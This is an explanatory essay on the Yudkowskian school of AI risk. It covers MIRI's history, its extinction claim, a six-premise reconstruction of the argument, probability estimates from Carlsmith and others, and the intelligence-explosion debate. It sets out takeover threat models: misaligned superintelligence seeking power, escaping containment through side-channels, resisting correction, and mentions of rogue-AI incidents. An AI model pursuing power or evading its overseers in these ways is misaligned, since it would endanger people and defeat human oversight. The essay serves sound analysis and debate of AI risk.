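# The Yudkowskian school of AI risk: its claims, its premises and its rivals

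## Who the Yudkowskians are and what they claim

The Yudkowskian school is a group of writers who argue that if anyone builds an artificial intelligence (AI) far more intelligent than humanity, using anything like present methods, it will kill everyone. The school is named after Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and researcher who began the argument in the early 2000s and is still its central figure. It is based at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that Yudkowsky founded in 2000. The best-known statement of the argument is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, published in September 2025.

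### How engineers make an AI, and four terms

The leading AI systems of 2026 are neural networks. A neural network is a very large set of numbers, or weights, that a computer combines with an input (a question, say) to produce an output (an answer). Nobody writes the weights by hand. They start out random, and a training program adjusts them. For a language model, the program takes a passage of text, has the network give a probability to every possible next word, and computes an error, which is small if the network gave the actual next word a high probability. Calculus then shows, for each weight, which way a slight change would shrink the error, and the program shifts every weight a little in that direction:

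new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the error with respect to that weight

After training on trillions of words this way, the network writes fluently. Further training adjusts the weights to favour answers that score well with human raters or automatic checks. The engineers choose the text, the shape of the network and the scoring rule, but they mostly have to test the finished weights to find out what they do. This is why Yudkowsky and Soares say that companies grow AIs rather than build them. Samuel's Vox article *The AI doomers are not making an argument. They’re selling a worldview* (2025) contrasts this with a television, whose makers understand its parts and how they work together.

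An artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI able to do the full range of human intellectual work. A superintelligence is well beyond that. *The Problem* (2024), MIRI's long statement of its case, defines it as an AI that substantially surpasses humans in every capacity, including economic, scientific and military ones. Excelling in one field is not enough. Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, as the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI #196* (2026), but Claude is still not a superintelligence in this sense.

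The word "superintelligence" has recently gained a much looser meaning. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) describes an executive order of September 2026 that requires US departments to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence" in their writing, so that the word covers even spam filters. MIRI launched an advertising campaign about extinction two months later. In *rcc's Shortform*, a forum post, rcc (2026) complained that MIRI never defined the word in the campaign and that many viewers might understand it in Trump's sense.

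Alignment is the work of getting an AI to have the goals its makers intend. P(doom) is slang for the probability someone assigns to AI causing human extinction or something about as bad. The number is hard to interpret because people often leave out the period it covers and their assumptions. MIRI quotes two figures from Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited scientists in the field. He would tell governments that there is a 10 per cent chance of AI wiping out humanity in the next 20 years. In April 2024 he also put the existential risk at more than 50 per cent, without specifying a period.

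### Who belongs to the school

A Yudkowskian is anyone who holds the position, with or without ties to MIRI. Yudkowsky, Soares and Rob Bensinger, who has written for MIRI for many years, are clear examples. Yudkowsky left school after the eighth grade and is self-taught; Soares was an engineer at Google until 2014. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) presented MIRI's statement to a forum audience under their own names, with Soares and Yudkowsky among the signatories.

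Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, who oppose the school, complain in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025) that people who worry about AI share no standard argument and no single text that a critic could answer. They too settle on Yudkowsky as the central figure, and on the 2025 book as the nearest thing to a canonical case.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom does not belong to the school, but his 2014 book *Superintelligence* drew on Yudkowsky's work and made several of the school's theses famous. Among them are that a very intelligent machine could have almost any goal, and that most goals would give it reasons to seek power. Bostrom thinks these theses imply a threat of catastrophe unless people solve a hard problem of control. He does not share the school's conviction that people are almost certain to fail with present methods.

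Mowshowitz is harder to classify. He accepts much of the argument and finds its conclusion probable but not certain. At Thanksgiving 2026 he gave thanks "that we are not dead yet, nor do we yet seem doomed". A member of the school could say the same, since Soares also thinks humanity might escape by stopping the companies. But Mowshowitz sees a real chance of survival even if nobody stops them, while Soares sees very little, so Mowshowitz is better described as close to the school than as a member of it.

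### From building AI to trying to stop it

Yudkowsky was 20 when he founded the institute, then called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, to speed up AI development. A reader commenting on *MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter* (2024) wrote that people often forget that the founders wanted to bring about the Singularity, a hoped-for leap to superhuman intelligence, "with no concern for friendliness". Yudkowsky soon came to doubt that a superintelligence would be benevolent by default, and the institute's aim became "friendly AI", a machine whose designers build in concern for people from the start. In 2004 he proposed that such an AI should pursue what people would want if they knew more and reasoned better than they do, a target he called coherent extrapolated volition.

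The school found its audience through blogs. Yudkowsky wrote alongside the economist Robin Hanson on Overcoming Bias from 2006, and in February 2009 he founded LessWrong, a site about how to reason well, where much of the debate over the school's ideas still takes place. In 2013 the institute took its present name and turned to mathematics. Its researchers studied how an ideal agent should reason and choose, and how to build one that would let its makers correct it or switch it off, a property that Soares, Yudkowsky and two co-authors called corrigibility in a 2015 paper. They hoped to finish the theory before anyone built the kind of AI it was meant for.

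Neural networks improved faster than the theory did. In late 2021 MIRI published a series of conversations in which Yudkowsky was openly pessimistic, and on 1 April 2022 he announced that the institute's new strategy was "death with dignity". Readers could take the announcement as an April Fools' joke, but *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) calls it only ostensibly a joke and quotes its opening: "humanity isn't going to solve the alignment problem, or even try very hard". Two months later Yudkowsky posted *AGI Ruin*, a numbered list of reasons to expect disaster.

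After a decade of trying to solve alignment, MIRI's leaders concluded that they would not solve it in time, and the institute turned towards policy and communications. In 2023 Yudkowsky called in *Time* magazine for a worldwide halt to large training runs. In January 2024 MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon (2024), wrote in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that policy and communications would probably rank above research from then on. Its policy aim was an international agreement among the major governments to stop progress towards smarter-than-human AI. The book of September 2025 presented the leaders' conclusion about alignment to the general public and became a *New York Times* bestseller.

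By mid-2026 MIRI looked more like a campaign than a mathematics institute. The newsletter *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026) reported the launch of a news channel, six new papers from its governance team and a run of media interviews. Events then brought it a larger audience. *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade* (Gioino, 2026) recounts that Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned in September and wrote that AI's own builders "earnestly believe" it might wipe out humanity before the decade is over. MIRI linked the resignation to a series of incidents with rogue AIs, and to calls from AI chief executives and over a thousand employees for a possible slowdown. Its leaders said policymakers had only recently heard of a danger MIRI had been describing for over two decades.

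### The claim and its condition

*The Problem*, by MIRI's researchers, says that human extinction is "the expected outcome" if people build superintelligence "with anything like the field's current technical understanding or methods". The book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is more definite. Its central sentence says that everyone will die if any group anywhere builds a superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques" (quoted in *AI ethics if someone builds it will we all die*, on the University of Texas site Ethics Unwrapped). In May, MIRI (2026) made a milder claim, that "the most likely outcome is catastrophe".

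These claims differ in strength. An outcome can be the most likely one at 60 per cent, or at less if there are several alternatives, and a catastrophe can leave survivors. The book's sentence allows for no other outcome and no survivors. MIRI's 2026 work gives no sign that its leaders have retreated to the milder version. The difference matters for every later argument, because evidence that is ample for "most likely" can fall far short of "everyone dies", and a critic who shows that the book is overconfident has not yet shown that building superintelligence is safe.

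All three versions begin with an "if", so they don't claim that superintelligence is inevitable. The last of the five key points in *The Problem* is that a sufficiently aggressive policy response can avert the catastrophe, and Soares, in a podcast interview that Gioino reports, said of extinction: "I don't think it's inevitable". *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a hostile review in Reason, says Yudkowsky and Soares believe that AI research will inevitably produce superintelligent machines and that these will inevitably kill everyone. The first of those is a misreading. The claim also doesn't include a date. MIRI's researchers expect superhuman AI fairly soon, and would be moderately surprised if it were still two decades off, but they could be wrong about the timing and right about what follows when it arrives.

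The words "anything like" are harder to define. In *AGI Ruin* Yudkowsky denies that people would survive AGI on the current path or on "any other pathway we can easily jump to". The condition therefore covers modest changes of technique but not a mature science of alignment. The school does not say where in the wide range between them the condition stops applying, so two careful readers of Yudkowsky could disagree about whether the prediction covers a substantially new way of training AI.

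### What the claim does not say

The school accepts that alignment is possible in principle. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky gives his usual illustration, a textbook from a hundred years in the future that contains all the simple ideas that turned out to work. He writes that people who had that book could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months.

Yudkowsky gives an example from neural networks. For decades, most of them passed their signals through a sigmoid function, an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at both ends. Training multiplies the slopes of these curves across layers, so in a network with many layers the product shrinks towards zero and the early layers hardly learn. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, is max(x, 0), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. It works much better, but the field took decades to find it, test it and adopt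 it. Yudkowsky thinks that alignment has robust answers of this sort, but that the builders of the first dangerous AI will be working with the equivalent of sigmoids and will get only one try. He does not claim that the problem would defeat human science given a century and unlimited retries.

Yudkowsky even wants superintelligence eventually. He told Samuel that humanity has nothing else to bet on if it is ever to colonise the galaxies.

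Yudkowsky also sets a very low bar for success: "if there are any survivors, you solved alignment". He would accept a powerful AGI that did the job he needs from it with a less than even chance of killing more than a billion people. He is asking for much less than agreement on values, so his standard avoids the common objection that nobody could say what an AI should be aligned to because humans disagree about values. He thinks almost all the difficulty is in getting from certain extinction to anything better.

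The Yudkowskian argument does not depend on whether machines can be conscious. MIRI defines superintelligence by what a system can do, and none of the five key points in *The Problem* concerns feeling or awareness. In this usage, an AI has a goal if it picks actions for their effect on some outcome and finds another route when something blocks the first.

An AI also doesn't need to hate people to kill them. The stock example in *AGI Ruin* is an AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. People's bodies are made of atoms that it could turn into paperclips, so it would make fewer if it left them alive.

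### The authors' own odds

Yudkowsky has put the chance of extinction at 99.5 per cent, and Soares told Samuel that it is "above 95 percent". Soares disliked the word "risk" for odds this high, and said that people in a car careening towards a cliff do not discuss "gravity risk".

It is unclear whether Yudkowsky's figure is conditional on someone building superintelligence. Samuel gives both numbers as odds on the claim that a superintelligence would kill everyone. Roose (2025) reports in *A.I.’s Prophet of Doom Wants to Shut It All Down*, a *New York Times* profile, that when they first met, Yudkowsky put the chance that AI was going to kill Roose at 99.5 per cent, with no condition attached. An unconditional figure that high would also be a political forecast that almost nothing will stop the companies in time. A treaty could lower it without changing anyone's view of the technical problem.

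Soares gave a different kind of number in October 2026. The interviewer Nicholas Thompson asked whether there was a better than even chance that humans would be gone in ten years, and Soares replied, in Gioino's account, "More than 50% that we don't have a decade". Set beside the 95 per cent of a year earlier, this can look like a softening. But it has a deadline, and it does not assume that anyone builds the machine. Leaving other causes aside, the two numbers fit together roughly like this:

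P(extinction within ten years) = P(someone builds it in time) × P(extinction, if someone builds it)

If the last term is 0.95, the product is above 0.5 when the chance that someone builds a superintelligence in the next ten years is above about 0.53. Soares can therefore give both answers while thinking this only slightly more likely than not.

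## The argument laid out as six premises

The school has written down the argument behind Soares's 95 per cent figure as a list at least five times since 2013. The lists overlap a good deal, but a critic who refutes an item on one may find it missing from the next. The philosopher David Chalmers once asked for a canonical version with premises and a conclusion. Bensinger supplied one, but said the school's members had reached their view by adjusting their probabilities in light of many separate observations rather than by deduction.

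### The school's own lists

Yudkowsky wrote the earliest of the five, MIRI's *Five theses, two lemmas, and a couple of strategic implications*, in 2013. These are the theses:

- **Intelligence explosion:** a sufficiently smart AI could quickly make itself far smarter, for instance by improving its own algorithms or by buying or stealing computer time.
- **Orthogonality:** a mind can combine great intelligence with almost any set of preferences.
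- **Convergent instrumental goals:** most final goals lead to some of the same intermediate ones, since it takes matter and energy to make either paperclips or a galaxy full of happy beings.
- **Complexity of value:** no short computer program could specify what humans want, even after they had thought it through.
- **Fragility of value:** a specification that is nearly right can be nearly worthless. Yudkowsky compares this to dialling nine of the ten digits of his phone number correctly, which does not reach someone 90 per cent similar to him.

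He drew two lemmas from them. The first was that programmers should have an AI work out what people would want on reflection, rather than give it a haphazard set of good-sounding aims. The second was that a friendly AI would take much more work to build than an unfriendly one, partly because its goals would have to survive a billion rounds of self-modification.

In MIRI's *Four Background Claims* (2015), Soares started at an earlier step in the argument. He claimed that humans have a general ability to solve problems, that AI systems could become much more intelligent than humans, that such systems' decisions would shape the future, and that those decisions would not be beneficial by default. He was least sure that an AI could gain a decisive technological or strategic advantage over humanity, though he still expected that it could.

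*AGI Ruin* (2022) is far longer, with 43 numbered items in Yudkowsky's original and 36 in the edited version that MIRI hosts. The edited version opens with three pillars: orthogonality, instrumental convergence and alignment difficulty. Alignment difficulty is the claim that deep technical obstacles make it hard to give a very smart AI the right goals, and 24 of the 36 items are about it. These items cover why good behaviour in safe training might not carry over to dangerous situations, why a system need not adopt the objective it is trained on, and why nobody can tell what it intends by inspecting its weights.

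Bensinger thought *AGI Ruin* put open technical problems ahead of the basics, so he wrote his own ten reasons, which appeared as MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023). Of the five lists, only his has an item on timing (he wrote that AGI could well be 5 or 15 years away) or one on engineers' poor record at making complicated new software reliable. *The Problem* (2025) then cut the case to five key points.

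| Claim | Five theses (2013) | Four claims (2015) | *AGI Ruin* (2022) | Ten reasons (2023) | *The Problem* (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI will far surpass humans | Intelligence explosion | Claims 1 and 2 | Item 1 | Reason 1 | Point 1 |
| It will have goals, perhaps any goals | Orthogonality | Part of claim 4 | Orthogonality | Reasons 2 and 3, recast in terms of plans | Point 2 |
| The goals will be wrong | Complexity and fragility of value; both lemmas | Claim 4 | Alignment difficulty; items 10 to 33 | Reasons 3, 4, 6, 7, 9 and 10 | Point 3 |
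| Most goals favour seeking power | Convergent instrumental goals | Part of claim 3 | Instrumental convergence | Reason 2 | Point 4, first half |
| The AI would win | Not listed | Claim 3 | Item 2 | Only in the summary | Point 4, second half |
| There is no second try | Not listed | Not listed | Item 3 | Touched on in reason 8 | Part of point 3 |
| What people should do | Get a friendly AI project ahead of its rivals | Prioritise safety research | Carry out a pivotal act | Not listed | Point 5: halt development |

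The biggest addition is the premise that there is no second try. Neither of the first two lists contains it, but in *AGI Ruin* Yudkowsky says that practically all of the real lethality comes from this.

The complexity and fragility of value, by contrast, became less central. In 2013 they were two of the five theses, and the danger was that programmers would specify the wrong goal. By 2025 MIRI's researchers thought that developers had no method for giving a system any particular goal, and were nowhere near having one. The difficulty of choosing a good goal is still part of the argument, but it is no longer the main reason to expect the AI's goals to be wrong.

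Goal-directedness has had a less settled history. The early lists assumed that an AI would have preferences. Bensinger tried to do without this assumption by arguing that the danger lies in plans themselves. In his view, a plan picked at random from those that would achieve some hugely ambitious technical feat would very probably kill everyone if carried out, whatever kind of system had produced it. *The Problem* returned to goals and made them a separate key point.

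The advice has changed the most. In 2013 Yudkowsky wanted a careful project to build self-improving AI before a sloppy one did. In 2022 he was looking for a pivotal act, a single large action that would use a powerful AI to stop anyone else from building an unaligned one. By 2025 MIRI wanted nobody to build superintelligence until people knew how to align it.

### Six premises

The following reconstruction keeps what the lists share:

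1. AI will far surpass human ability.
2. It will pursue goals, and these could be almost any goals.
3. Present training methods will instil the wrong ones.
4. Almost any goal gives an AI reason to seek power.
5. A misaligned superintelligence would win a conflict with humanity, and humans would die.
6. There is no second try.

The conclusion is that AI will kill everyone if companies carry on towards superintelligence with anything like present methods.

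If any one of the six premises is false, people have a way to survive. If AI levels off near human ability, contrary to premise 1, people can probably keep it in check. The argument needs both halves of premise 2, because a superintelligence with no goals might only answer questions, and one whose intelligence made it kind would be no threat. If premise 3 is false, the machine's goals are roughly what its makers intended. If premise 4 is false, the machine may have strange goals and still leave people alone. If premise 5 is false, it tries to take power and fails, or succeeds and lets people live.

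The argument needs premise 6 because the school's claim covers methods "anything like" today's, which includes today's methods after some years of repair. Engineers usually repair a method by watching it fail. If they could do that with superintelligence, the faults of present training would show only that the methods needed more repair.

The school's claim is conditional, so it could be true even if premise 1 were false. But the school's political case for a treaty depends on premise 1, because there would be no reason for a treaty about a machine that nobody can build.

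Some of the premises are conceptual, meaning that they can be assessed by thinking about what intelligence and goals are. The second half of premise 2, the orthogonality thesis, is the clearest case because it is about which minds are possible. Premise 4 is also mostly conceptual, since it follows from how means relate to ends, although it requires a world where power is worth having. Premises 1, 3 and 5 are empirical. They depend on how far the technology can go, what training does to a network, and what weapons or machines a superintelligence could devise. Premise 6 is a mixture. People cannot try again once they are dead, but whether they can learn enough beforehand from weaker AIs is an empirical question.

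The conceptual premises are easier to defend, but they prove less. Orthogonality shows that a superintelligence with terrible goals could exist, not that anyone is likely to build one. Yudkowsky used the thesis in 2013 to show that a friendly AI is possible, since "almost any goals" includes good ones. So the argument needs premise 3 to get from "could" to "will". Experiments with present AI systems also bear most directly on that premise.

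### Carlsmith's version and his estimates

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, split a similar argument into six premises, gave them a deadline of 2070, and estimated the probability of each, assuming all the earlier ones were true. He worked at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and did not share the school's near-certainty.

| Carlsmith's premise (by 2070) | Estimate |
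|---|---|
| People can build, at a feasible cost, AI that outperforms the best humans at tasks that bring power, makes plans, and understands what power would do for it | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| It is much harder to build such AI without unintended power-seeking than to build a version that has the flaw and still looks attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
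| The power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5 per cent. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent. He considered all these numbers uncertain. When he assigned low and high probabilities to the premises, the result ranged from about 1 to about 40 per cent, and his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 per cent, depending partly on his mood.

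Carlsmith's argument differs from the Yudkowskian one in more than its numbers. It ends with people losing power for good, whether or not they die. It does not require a very fast rise in AI abilities or a single AI that takes over the world. It also includes a stage at which AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage and people can still respond. Carlsmith thought they might well respond in time, so he gave only a 40 per cent chance that this disaster would lead to the loss of all human power. Premise 6 of the Yudkowskian argument leaves much less room for recovery.

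Carlsmith worried that the number of steps might be lowering his answer, so he also condensed the argument into three. He gave 65 per cent to the AI being feasible by 2070, 35 per cent to alignment being much harder than building something that merely looks safe, and 20 per cent to catastrophe if both were true. The result was again about 5 per cent. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares gave the same three steps 85, 95 and 95 per cent. The result was 77 per cent, which he thought was probably still too low.

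Most of the chance of survival in Soares's estimate came from the possibility that humanity has more time than he expects. Without the step about timing, his risk estimate is 90 per cent (0.95 × 0.95) and Carlsmith's is 7 per cent (0.35 × 0.20). Both men used the same breakdown, so the gap comes from their disagreement about how hard alignment is and what happens when it fails.

Other reviewers' estimates varied even more widely. The philosopher David Thorstad put the overall risk at 0.00002 per cent, largely because he gave 0.1 per cent to the premise about alignment difficulty and 0.5 per cent to the permanent loss of human power. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo put it at 65 per cent. His estimates for the six premises in Carlsmith's report multiply to only 44 per cent, so he evidently thought the product left out some of the risk.

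### The dispute over multiplying

The multiplication itself is sound. For any claims A, B and C,

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B, given A) × P(C, given A and B)

If six premises, estimated in this way, are each 90 per cent likely, the conclusion is 53 per cent likely. At 70 per cent each, it is 12 per cent likely. MIRI's research leaders put the probability of extinction above 90 per cent without an aggressive policy response soon. To reach that figure by multiplying six equally likely premises, each would have to be more than 98 per cent likely. Many critics think nobody could be that sure of six separate claims about a machine that does not exist.

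One critic of the 2025 book counted five places where the path to extinction might break. He gave a 10 per cent chance that nobody builds superintelligent agents, 70 per cent that ordinary training makes them safe enough, 70 per cent that researchers solve alignment if it does not, 60 per cent that people shut AI down after a near miss, and 20 per cent that the AI could not kill or disempower everyone anyway. Extinction or disempowerment needs all five to fail:

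0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 2.6 per cent

The critic still found this number, about one chance in forty, appalling. The two steps about alignment affect it most, and they are hard to estimate separately. If ordinary training failed, that would show alignment to be harder than the critic now believes, so the chance of solving it by other means ought to be lower. Reducing that chance from 70 to 30 per cent would raise the total to 6 per cent.

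Yudkowsky had objected to this kind of estimate years earlier, in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*. His example was the forecaster Nate Silver, who had divided Donald Trump's path to the 2016 Republican nomination into six stages and concluded that Trump would probably fail at one of them, but Trump passed them all. Yudkowsky thinks such estimates go wrong in three ways. People don't revise their estimates for later stages enough when they imagine that the earlier ones have come true. They overlook other routes to the same outcome, which would make some stages unnecessary. They also avoid very high probabilities, so a sceptic can add stages and, in the words that Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* quotes from him, "drive the apparent probability of anything down to zero".

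Yudkowsky singled out an estimate by the blogger Jeff Kaufman as a ridiculous case. Kaufman had broken down the chance that cryonics works, meaning that people frozen after death will one day live again. In his reply, *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman granted that people can misuse the method, but he did not give it up, and he pointed readers to a later version with estimates from more people. Yudkowsky advised avoiding this style of reasoning altogether at the end of *The multiple stage fallacy*.

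The complaint about dependence is correct, but dependence can raise the probability that all six premises are true only so far. An AI that far surpasses human ability is also more likely to win a conflict, so someone who accepts premise 1 should think premise 5 more likely than before. Suppose each premise, taken alone, has a 90 per cent chance of being true. If the premises are independent, the probability that all six are true is 53 per cent. If they are either all true or all false, it is 90 per cent. That is the maximum, because the six together can't be more probable than the least probable of them. Someone who gives premise 3 a 40 per cent chance can therefore give all six together at most 40 per cent, however strongly they depend on one another.

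That limit could be lifted only by another route to extinction that does not depend on the doubtful premise. The school believes there are many. In July 2022 Soares, posting as So8res (2022), wrote in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* that most of the possible outcomes are ruin and that people must steer a narrow course to avoid it. He put the chance of ruin in our lifetimes above 90 per cent. MIRI's researchers compare the possible outcomes to lottery tickets, most of which lose. On this view, the optimist's case depends on many things all going right.

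The forecaster Eli Lifland made a similar complaint in *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. He thought Carlsmith should have asked how people reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. He argued that asking only how they avoid one catastrophe biases the estimate of the risk downwards.

The choice of framing can reverse the result. If survival needs six things to go right and each has a 70 per cent chance, the chance of survival is 12 per cent and the chance of catastrophe is 88 per cent. But the forum post *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* points out that a pessimist can abuse the method as easily as an optimist can. With ten independent routes to disaster at 5 per cent each, the chance of at least one happening is 40 per cent. If someone overestimates each route at 10 per cent, the total rises to 65 per cent. Bensinger conceded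 part of this in his ten reasons. He did not regard a large number of routes to failure as conclusive, because NASA's launches usually succeed even though many things have to go right at once.

Many of the routes the school lists are also different ways to support the same premise. Bensinger names several advantages, such as speed and mathematical ability, any one of which could put AI far ahead of humans, but these all support premise 1. The many ways a superintelligence might attack all support premise 5. Neither group answers a critic who doubts premise 3, because an AI with the right goals would not use its advantages to attack anyone. To reach its conclusion without premise 3, the school needs cases such as one that Carlsmith raised with Soares, in which alignment turns out to be easy and people get it wrong anyway.

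Carlsmith had anticipated much of the dispute. He called his estimate a lower bound because a catastrophe could happen even if some of his six premises were false, though he would have added only a percentage point or two for that. He also warned that stating an argument in very few premises can hide how much it assumes.

### Premises that readers found between the lines

Some readers who agree with much of the 2025 book think it relies on premises that it hardly argues for. *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a review in The Argument, lists three premises that Yudkowsky and Soares do defend at length: a superintelligence could destroy humanity, it would almost surely want something that destroys humanity as a side effect, and all existing plans to prevent this will fail.

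The reviewer adds two premises that the book leaves implicit. One is that nobody will soon be able to build a superintelligence that answers questions honestly and has no long-term goals beyond that. This is the first half of premise 2, and the reviewer thinks most of the intelligent disagreement with the book is about it, because many people picture a much better ChatGPT rather than an independent agent. The other is that waiting for more warning signs before acting makes no sense. This goes with premise 6 and depends on how suddenly superintelligence could arrive. The reviewer thought the weakest part of the book was the idea that a company might stumble into superintelligence overnight.

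This reviewer accepts the claim in the book's title but doubts premise 1, betting that the companies will fail to build what the book describes. The reviewer still calls it outrageous that anyone is trying.

The post *Nontrivial pillars of IABIED*, whose title abbreviates the book's, comes from a reader who believes the argument and wanted to know where it would break if it were wrong. The reader found three pillars:

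- **"General Intelligence Transfers Hard".** A general system tends to beat specialised ones even at their own speciality. If so, people could not stop a rogue AI's tiny machines with a specialised AI built for defence.
- **"Reality is Full of Side-channels".** A clever enough adversary will find a way round any barrier that its designers did not think of, so people cannot rely on locking a superintelligence in.
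- **"The Gods are Weak".** Engineers with big enough computers can soon outdo natural selection at nearly everything, including the human brain.

The first two pillars support premise 5, and the last, the weakness of natural selection, supports premise 1. The reader still found this last pillar highly questionable in principle, although it was holding up surprisingly well in practice. Evolution is still far better than engineers at making robust physical things that grow and do not decay, and a mind that runs for a long time in a messy world may need many tricks that nobody has found.

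One commenter on the post set the argument out as a chain of seven claims and noted that the conclusion can be very probable only if every claim is. The commenter thought the weakest claims were those about what the AI would want and whether people could correct it. Another commenter questioned how much alignment a good outcome requires. The school tends to assume that people must be able to give an AI whatever goals they choose. This commenter suggested that it might be enough to be able to instil a small set of goals, chosen because they are both desirable and feasible to instil, which would make premise 3 harder to defend.

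## Premise 1: AI will far surpass human ability

In their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares treat intelligence as two kinds of work, predicting the world and steering it towards a chosen outcome. A chess program predicts its opponent's replies and steers the game towards checkmate, but it can do nothing else. People can predict and steer in fields their ancestors never encountered, such as surgery or tax law. The school thinks this general ability, rather than strength or agility, put humans in charge of the planet.

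The definition covers much more than academic ability. Calming an angry customer and planning a war both require predicting what other people will do and acting on it. A mathematician who can't persuade a grant committee is good at one kind of steering and bad at another. The definition does not require consciousness.

Some people doubt that there is a general ability that could be built into a machine. They think the mind is a collection of special-purpose modules and that computers will go on improving one task at a time. In MIRI's *Four Background Claims*, Soares attributes versions of this view to Robin Hanson. Soares finds it hard to reconcile with how readily people master things for which no module could have evolved. He also thinks the genus *Homo*, at 2.8 million years old, is too young for evolution to have added anything extremely complicated to an ape's brain. Language models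 have since made the modular view less plausible, because a single network trained largely to predict text can now write software and prove theorems.

### Why AI would not stop at the human level

The school argues that brains are nowhere near the best that physics allows, so the human level is not a natural stopping point for AI. MIRI's researchers point out that transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. A computer would not necessarily think ten million times faster, since a language model needs a vast number of switching operations to produce one word. But current systems already write prose and code far faster than any person can.

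Copying may matter as much as speed. A trained network is a file of numbers, so a company could run thousands of copies of an AI scientist as soon as it had trained one, each with all the original's knowledge. Raising and educating a human scientist takes over twenty years. Engineers, or the AI itself, can also retrain a network or change its structure, while people can't redesign their brains.

Biology also limited the size of human brains. A baby's head has to fit through the birth canal, and a much wider canal would make it harder to walk upright. Giving an AI ten times as much hardware is expensive, but it is easier than getting around those limits. Soares thinks that finding humans to be perfect reasoners would be as surprising as finding that aeroplanes could not fly faster than birds.

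MIRI's favourite example is the board game Go. Within a year, Go programs went from never having beaten even the weakest professionals in a match to beating the strongest every time. AlphaGo Zero, a later program from the company DeepMind, started with only the rules and was better than any human after three days of playing against itself.

Go suits computers unusually well, though. Its rules are exact, the winner is never in doubt, and a program can play millions of games without touching the outside world. Mathematics is similar in that a computer can check a formal proof. Medicine and diplomacy offer no such quick way to check results. AI might surpass humans in those fields as well, but AlphaGo Zero's three days are a poor guide to how long that would take.

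### The intelligence explosion

An AI that can do AI research might speed up its own improvement. The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that, because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine that beat people at every such activity could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) treats the idea as a question about returns on investment and compares it to a nuclear chain reaction, whose growth depends on how many further fissions each fission causes on average.

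In a pile of uranium, a neutron can split an atom, which releases neutrons that can split more atoms. The multiplication factor k is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. For AI, k would be the further improvement that each improvement yields. If the first improvement counts as 1, it yields k more, which yields k², and so on:

total = 1 + k + k² + k³ + …

When k is below 1, this adds up to 1/(1 − k). At k = 0.5, one improvement yields two in all, counting the first. At k = 0.9 it yields ten, and then the AI levels off. At k = 1 or above, the total grows without limit. With k = 1.1, the first 50 terms add up to about 1,160. No real machine could improve for ever, so k would have to fall below 1 eventually, but the AI might be far above human ability by then.

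The speed of an explosion also depends on how long each round takes. In the first man-made chain reaction, in Chicago in December 1942, k was 1.0006 and the neutron level doubled every two minutes, slowly enough that Enrico Fermi could calmly shut it down after 28 minutes. It was that slow only because a small share of the neutrons came out late. Without them, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second with the same k. In AI, building a chip factory is a slow way to reinvest, while rewriting software and buying or stealing computer time are quick ones. The explosion Yudkowsky describes needs a k well above 1 from the quick ways alone.

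He contrasted three cases. In the "fizzle", k is below 1 because the easy discoveries run out, and millions of copies of the mathematician John von Neumann would achieve only a little more than one copy would. In "combustion", k is slightly above 1, as it seems to have been for the world economy, and AI speeds up growth gradually. In the explosion, k is far above 1.

Yudkowsky favoured the idea of an intelligence explosion partly because of human evolution. Going from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the previous step, so each gain in intelligence does not seem to have been exponentially harder than the last. He called this short version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified". It is also indirect, because engineers do not search for improvements in the way natural selection does. He also did not want to base any argument on the comparison with uranium,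 because an AI with goals, unlike uranium in a reactor, might resist attempts to control it.

### The objections of Hanson and Christiano

In late 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky argued in a long series of blog posts about whether an AI could improve itself very quickly, or "foom". Hanson held that progress comes from many small innovations across the economy. Because each project draws on everyone else's work and rivals copy its advances, he thought no single AI would get far ahead of the rest of the world. He still expected enormous change, with the economy doubling in size every one to twelve months, but he thought people would have some chance to react.

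Yudkowsky answered that past growth is a poor guide to AI. People could not use the large gains from farming, science and computers to make their own brains larger or faster, but an AI could use its gains this way.

The industry that has grown up since fits neither picture well. A few very general networks do work that Hanson would have expected from many specialised tools. But several companies have models of similar strength, and all of them depend on chips and capital from the wider economy. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* objects, much as Hanson does, that intense competition between companies or countries drives progress more than technical skill does. That is probably true of 2025, the year it discusses. But competition also gives companies a reason to automate their research, so it is only weak evidence against the feedback loop.

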